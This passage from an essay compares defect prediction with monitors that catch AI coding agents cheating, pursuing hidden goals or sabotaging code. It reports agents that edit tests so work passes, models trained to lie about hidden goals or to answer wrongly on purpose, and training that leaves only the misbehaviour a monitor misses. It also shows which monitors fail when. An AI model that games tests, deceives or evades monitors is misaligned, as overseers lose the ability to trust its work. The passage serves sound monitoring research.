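Other researchers have had less success with internal signals. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a study by Cooney, Africa and Irving in which probes were ineffective on models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. They also cite work by Sheshadri and others in which methods for reading a model's internal states didn't make an AI agent better at auditing models for hidden behavior.

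In principle, internal signals are most useful for detecting hidden goals. If two models both say that they have no hidden goal and only one is lying, their answers alone don't show which. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore tested their own probes on seven of the Cooney team's models and one that they had trained themselves. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last, which was trained to answer mathematics questions wrongly on purpose.

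This is good evidence that the earlier failure came at least partly from the probes or their training data, and not from a lack of any signal. However, a much simpler method did about as well. It asks the model whether it told the truth and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Its median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. But on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the probes clearly beat this method at low false-positive rates.

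The result from Sheshadri's team is harder to compare because an auditing agent has to decide what to look for and how to interpret what it finds. An accurate signal might not improve the agent's conclusions, just as Google's developers got a sound ranking of risky files but did nothing with it.

### Applying the tests from defect prediction

The table applies some of the checks that defect prediction researchers learned to make.

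| Check | Cheating on tests | Vulnerable functions | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the bad cases came from | A prompt that invited cheating | Disclosed vulnerabilities | Secret instructions |
| What separated training from testing | Different problems | Different projects and weakness types | Different kinds of data altogether |
| Simplest baseline | Whether the agent edited the tests | The same model's answer | The same model's answer |
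| Where the cut-off came from | The other half of the test problems | No cut-off, pairs only | The test cases themselves |

Jiang and colleagues test simple baselines the most thoroughly, and those baselines do surprisingly well. On problems with editable tests, a yes-or-no flag for whether the agent had edited them had an AUC of 0.920. Cheating runs tended to end with shorter responses, so length was also predictive, but in the opposite direction from most defect data. Ranking the shortest responses first would give an AUC of 0.784, better than the 0.672 from asking Qwen3-8B about the same files.

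They also removed an input that contained part of the answer. One version of the regression had a feature that was present only for runs that GPT-5.4 had judged. The screen had chosen those runs partly because they looked suspicious, so the feature carried information about the label. On read-only problems, the regression scored 0.883 with this feature and 0.500 without it, since the remaining features described only edits to a test file that nobody could edit.

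Some probes transferred to a new kind of cheating much better than others. When the team trained five probes only on problems with editable tests and ran them on problems with read-only tests, the AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.96. The probe that averages the eight highest token scores did best. After training on both kinds of problem, all five scored at least 0.995. The lesson for a company is to collect examples of each kind of cheating it worries about, since it can't be sure it has picked the probe that transfers.

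Replacing the agent changed the ranking of the monitors. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, almost all the cheating consisted of edits to the tests. The regression alone had an AUC of 0.995, the eight-token probe 0.920, and the combination 0.987. The combination gives each part equal weight, so the weaker probes lowered its AUC. A second signal is worth adding only if it catches cases the first one misses, and a team has to check this again for each agent.

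When the team removed the invitation to cheat from the read-only prompt, cheating fell from 22% of runs to 0.9%, or 37 runs in 4,000. The eight-token probe, with its cut-off unchanged, flagged 73% of those 37 runs and 0.1% of the honest runs. When the model could edit the tests, it cheated about as often without the phrase "by any means necessary" as with it.

In the hidden tasks, every step after the first harmful one counts as bad, so later steps are more likely to be bad than earlier ones. Adding a baseline that ranks steps by their position in the session would show how much of each monitor's score comes from this.

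### Access, cost and explanation

The choice often depends on who has access to the agent's internal states. The probes for cheating and for hidden tasks read those states, so only the agent's developer, or a company that runs an open-weight agent on its own computers, can use them. A company that rents its agent would have to probe a second model, as Wiryadi did. This may lose little accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B again over the finished files, a probe on the new states had an AUC of 0.998, higher than that of any probe on the states recorded while it wrote the code. But Qwen3-8B was reading its own code, and a different model might not do as well.

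Without access to internal states, a company in the cheating study's position would have had to rely on the regression, which had a recall of 75% instead of 99%.

Probes also need less computation here, as they did for Gemini. The eight-token probe took 3 milliseconds, compared with about 26 for the agent to produce one token. The prompted monitor took 36 milliseconds and had to process another 1,140 tokens. These times don't include the work of adding a probe to a system that serves many users at once. The probes for hidden tasks need slightly more computation, because the model has to process a question and two answers after each step. A text monitor has to process the whole session so far each time it scores a step. To reduce this processing on BashArena, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 score only every fourth step and the last one, while the probes scored every step.

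The eight-token probe also takes little enough compute to make early warning practical while the agent is still writing, which a monitor that compares finished files can't provide. The probe's AUC was 0.917 halfway through the agent's last response and 0.949 three-quarters of the way through.

Text monitors are better at explanation than probes, though a probe can narrow the search. The hidden-task probes point to a step in the session, and the eight highest-scoring tokens might point to a line of code, but nobody has tested that with reviewers. The regression's features are easier to act on, because an engineer can check a claim like "The agent removed three test cases" in seconds.

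A probe could raise the alarm and a language model could explain it, but the explanation shouldn't decide whether the alarm reaches a person. The reviewers in Wiryadi's study usually gave the same verdict on a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A model that behaves this way would either confirm nearly every alarm or dismiss nearly every one, including the correct ones.

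## When the author hides the flaw

People tend to make honest mistakes in recognizable circumstances, and defect predictors learn those circumstances from past bugs. An author who plants a flaw can choose the circumstances, so the comparison between defect prediction and code monitoring is weakest when the agent may be sabotaging the code.

### The argument against the comparison

1. A defect predictor works because future defective changes resemble past ones.
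2. They resemble one another because honest mistakes are more likely under certain conditions, such as in large changes or unfamiliar files.
3. A saboteur chooses what to change and can do serious harm without any of these conditions.
4. There are too few known cases of sabotage for a predictor to learn what sabotage looks like instead.
5. Success with honest mistakes is therefore little reason to expect success with sabotage.

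*Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction via Bi-modal Change Representation Learning* (2024) lists similarity between past and future changes as an assumption of just-in-time prediction. The assumption holds reasonably well for unintentional bugs. Kamei's team found that larger changes tended to be riskier, even if SZZ's labels exaggerate the effect.

The idea that a small change can do great harm is much older than defect prediction. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes a US Air Force review of Multics, an early operating system. In their 1974 report, the reviewers raised the possibility of a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a system. A tiny change to an innocent-looking function would have let anyone who supplied one very unlikely input read or alter the system's protected memory.

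The argument is only that a saboteur can depart from the pattern of honest mistakes. We would have to look at actual cases to know whether saboteurs do.

### How an attacker gained control of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. Jia Tan then did more than two years of useful work, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). The project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid and short of time. Other accounts, probably fake, sent emails complaining about slow progress and pressing for a new maintainer. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on affected computers without logging in.

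By then Jia Tan was one of the project's most experienced contributors. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) attributes 17.4% of the project's commits to this account and notes that most of its contributions are still in the code. If a defect predictor had learned that experienced authors introduce fewer bugs, Jia Tan's history would have lowered the risk score of the malicious changes.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor about five weeks after it went in. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors, as he explained in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who is not a security researcher, at first suspected a problem in one version of Linux. By the time he found the backdoor, it had mostly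 reached only pre-release versions.

The case supports the argument about inputs, because the author's record was reassuring but misleading. The hidden flaw also had side effects that somebody could notice without suspecting sabotage. It would be unwise to count on such side effects, because the discovery depended on one person investigating a half-second delay.

### Looking for malicious commits

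*Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool meant to detect malicious commits without reading the code. The tool checks whether a change is unusually large for the project or its author, whether it touches build or configuration files, and whether the author has worked on those files before. It also considers rejected proposals and rates each author as trusted or untrusted, using facts such as the age of their account. It flags a change that breaks a large enough share of its rules. Several of the tool's inputs closely resemble some of Kamei's 14 measures.

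It flagged the malicious commit in 8 of 15 infected repositories, a recall of 53%. In a separate test on 100 ordinary repositories, it flagged fewer than 1% of commits in 56 of them and fewer than 5% in 99.

The paper's abstract presents the recall and the 1% figure together, but they come from different settings. For the recall test, the team lowered the share of broken rules needed for a flag from 50% to 33%, and chose that setting using the same 15 repositories. At 33%, the tool flagged 114 of about 2,300 commits, or 5%. Only about one in 14 of those flagged commits was malicious.

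The recall is also based on fewer distinct attacks than it seems. Thirteen of the 15 repositories contained the same malware, Octopus Scanner. Because it spreads by altering projects' build files, the people who committed it may not have known it was there. Of the other two cases, the tool caught one, in which a contributor added a malicious package to event-stream after its owner had granted them extra privileges. It missed the other, in which a company's employee added advertising to a code editor's plug-in.

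The tool had rated the author as trusted in all seven cases it missed and in six of the eight it caught, so its measure of trust contributed to at most two catches.

In *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories*, Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on how people normally work together on a project, so they didn't need examples of sabotage. The network flagged departures from that pattern and found 15 of 19 malicious commits. Shree's *Can You Trust the Commit?* reports the team's comparison with a rebuilt version of the older Anomalicious, which found five of the 19. The newer method wrongly flagged 0.70% of commits, against 3.96% for Anomalicious, but its false-positive rate averaged by project was slightly higher, at 10.75% against 9.77%.

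These 19 cases also overlap. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli point out in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) that many are student projects infected with the same worm.

Unusual behavior is often innocent, too. After the XZ attack, Nealon wrote two rules based on Jia Tan's record and applied them to XZ Utils and 19 similar projects. Each rule flagged Jia Tan and three other people. Together they flagged five others, and Nealon found an ordinary explanation for each. One had recently taken over a project after meeting its former maintainer in person. Nealon wrote the rules with Jia Tan in mind, so the result can't be used to estimate how many other attackers they would catch.

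According to *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a record of an industry meeting on software security, practitioners knew of no efficient way to detect malicious activity beyond such rules of thumb.

### Too few cases to learn from

Gonzalez's team says the main obstacle to better detectors is the lack of known malicious commits. To avoid alarming users, maintainers usually delete an infected repository or remove the malicious commit from its history, so researchers lose the evidence.

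Even complete records would contain few examples of sabotage. If one change in 10,000 were sabotage, Kamei's collection of 250,000 changes would include about 25 cases, alongside tens of thousands of changes that introduced ordinary bugs. The known cases may also be atypical, because they are the ones somebody found. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) reports that participants in a government meeting thought there had almost certainly been many attacks like XZ that nobody caught, though uncaught attacks can't be counted.

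Researchers who study AI sabotage have the same problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models rarely deceive people spontaneously. Researchers therefore create the bad cases themselves, in two main ways:

| | Sabotage on instruction | Trained-in sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Give the model a secret harmful task | Train the model to pursue a hidden goal |
| What researchers know | Which runs included the task | Which goal they tried to instill |
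| Main difference from spontaneous sabotage | The model has just read an order to do harm | Researchers chose the goal, and the training may leave traces of its own |

Both kinds of test are good for finding weaknesses. If an agent loosens permission checks on instruction and the monitor misses the change, the company knows its monitoring has a gap. Researchers can also compare two monitors on the same cases, or check whether a monitor trained on one kind of sabotage recognizes the other.

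A good score is harder to interpret, because it may not carry over to spontaneous sabotage. Such tests also can't measure how often an agent would sabotage code unprompted, because the researchers decide how many runs contain sabotage. A company can use the results to reject a bad monitor, but not to estimate its remaining risk.

### When the monitor's score trains the author

The programmers in most defect data sets never saw a predictor's score, so they had no reason to change their habits to lower it. But an AI developer can use a monitor's score to train a model, rewarding the model for work that gets a low score.

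Such training can make the model behave better, but it can also leave only the bad behavior that the monitor misses, and the reward is the same either way. Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 80 of them. If training removes exactly those 80 cases, 20 remain. That is an improvement, but the monitor's recall has fallen from 80% to zero.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that adding a monitor's score to the training reward made that monitor less accurate in all three test environments. But when Jiang and colleagues used a probe's score as a penalty, they found that detection stayed accurate, and the penalty cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%.

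A developer can't assume the better outcome, so it needs a second check whose scores it never uses in training. The same problem can arise without training if a company tries several models or prompts and keeps whichever sets off the fewest alarms.

### Catching the flaw without proving intent

One reply is that a monitor doesn't have to determine whether a flaw is deliberate. At another industry meeting, recorded in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a participant described a policy of treating every commit as possibly malicious, and others agreed. Under such a policy, the agent's loosened permission check gets the same review whatever the reason.

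Participants in the government meeting were concerned that malicious commits can look like errors, which makes intent hard to establish. But ordinary checks have some chance of finding a flaw that looks like an ordinary error. This reasoning is sound, though the meetings provide no measurements of how much sabotage a policy of relying on such checks stops.

Another reply is that a model's internal states may contain information that its code and explanations leave out. Hollinsworth's team has some evidence for this, since its probes could usually detect when a model was lying about a hidden goal. However, the probes detect statements a model believes to be false, and the team doesn't claim they detect harmful intent. The evidence also comes from behavior that models were instructed or trained to show, so it is unclear whether it extends to spontaneous sabotage.

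The best measurements concern the reply that quality checks can catch deliberate flaws. Many projects already use *fuzz testing*, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Kokkonis and colleagues extended it to look for backdoors. Their tool, Lily, works like this:

1. Run the new version of the program on inputs saved from earlier tests. Record which combinations of *system calls* it makes, meaning requests to the operating system such as opening a file.
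2. Fuzz the new version for ten minutes.
3. If an input produces a combination that isn't in the record, run the same input on the old version.
4. Raise an alarm if the old version doesn't produce that combination.

The team tested Lily on 13 commits with planted backdoors, running it 20 times on each. It raised an alarm in 90% of these runs and in 0.2% of runs on 432 harmless commits. Lily requires behavior to be both new and unusual, and using either condition alone gave false alarms in 10% or 14% of runs.

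Three of the 13 backdoors came from real attacks (XZ wasn't one of them), and the researchers had designed the other ten for an earlier benchmark. Lily caught the real backdoors in 50 of 60 runs (83%) and the artificial ones in 183 of 200 (92%), but three real backdoors are too few to establish a difference.

Ganz and colleagues argue that program analysis is unlikely to spot backdoors because its designers had accidental defects in mind. Lily is partial evidence against this because it uses fuzzing, an ordinary testing method. But fuzzing normally looks only for crashes and memory errors, so the team had to add a check for suspicious behavior. Lily looks for hidden access, so its results don't apply to sabotage such as an evaluation script that drops the worst results.

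Human review has stopped some deliberate flaws as well. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* describes how University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately faulty changes to Linux developers. A later review found that none had reached the main version. One incident isn't enough to estimate the recall of human review.

### Which lessons still apply

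Testing rules matter more when the cases are few and similar. If researchers split the 15 Anomalicious repositories at random, Octopus Scanner would almost certainly appear in both training and testing. A trained detector could then score well by recognizing one piece of malware. Researchers should keep all cases of the same attack on one side of the split.

Base rates affect precision in the same way whether a flaw is deliberate or accidental. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily's reported rates would produce, on average, about 20 false alarms and 0.9 real ones per 10,000 commits, a precision of 4%.

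The lessons about adoption also hold. Google's developers wanted warnings they could act on, and Lily comes close to providing them. In a real attack on the file-transfer program vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven that a reviewer could check. But unlike most bug warnings, an alarm about sabotage can amount to an accusation. Nealon advises investigators not to presume malice, since most of the people the rules flagged had done nothing wrong.

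The lessons about inputs are weaker. Change size, file history and the author's experience remain useful for finding ordinary bugs, but a low risk score based on them is not good evidence that a change is free of sabotage. Learning from past cases is even less dependable. Teams usually retrain an aging defect predictor on recent bugs, but a company with no confirmed sabotage has no equivalent cases to train on.

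Reviewing changes at random becomes more valuable when the author hides the flaw, because the selection doesn't depend on what sabotage looks like. If an agent sabotages 1% of its changes, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer still has to recognize the flaw. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss much rarer sabotage.
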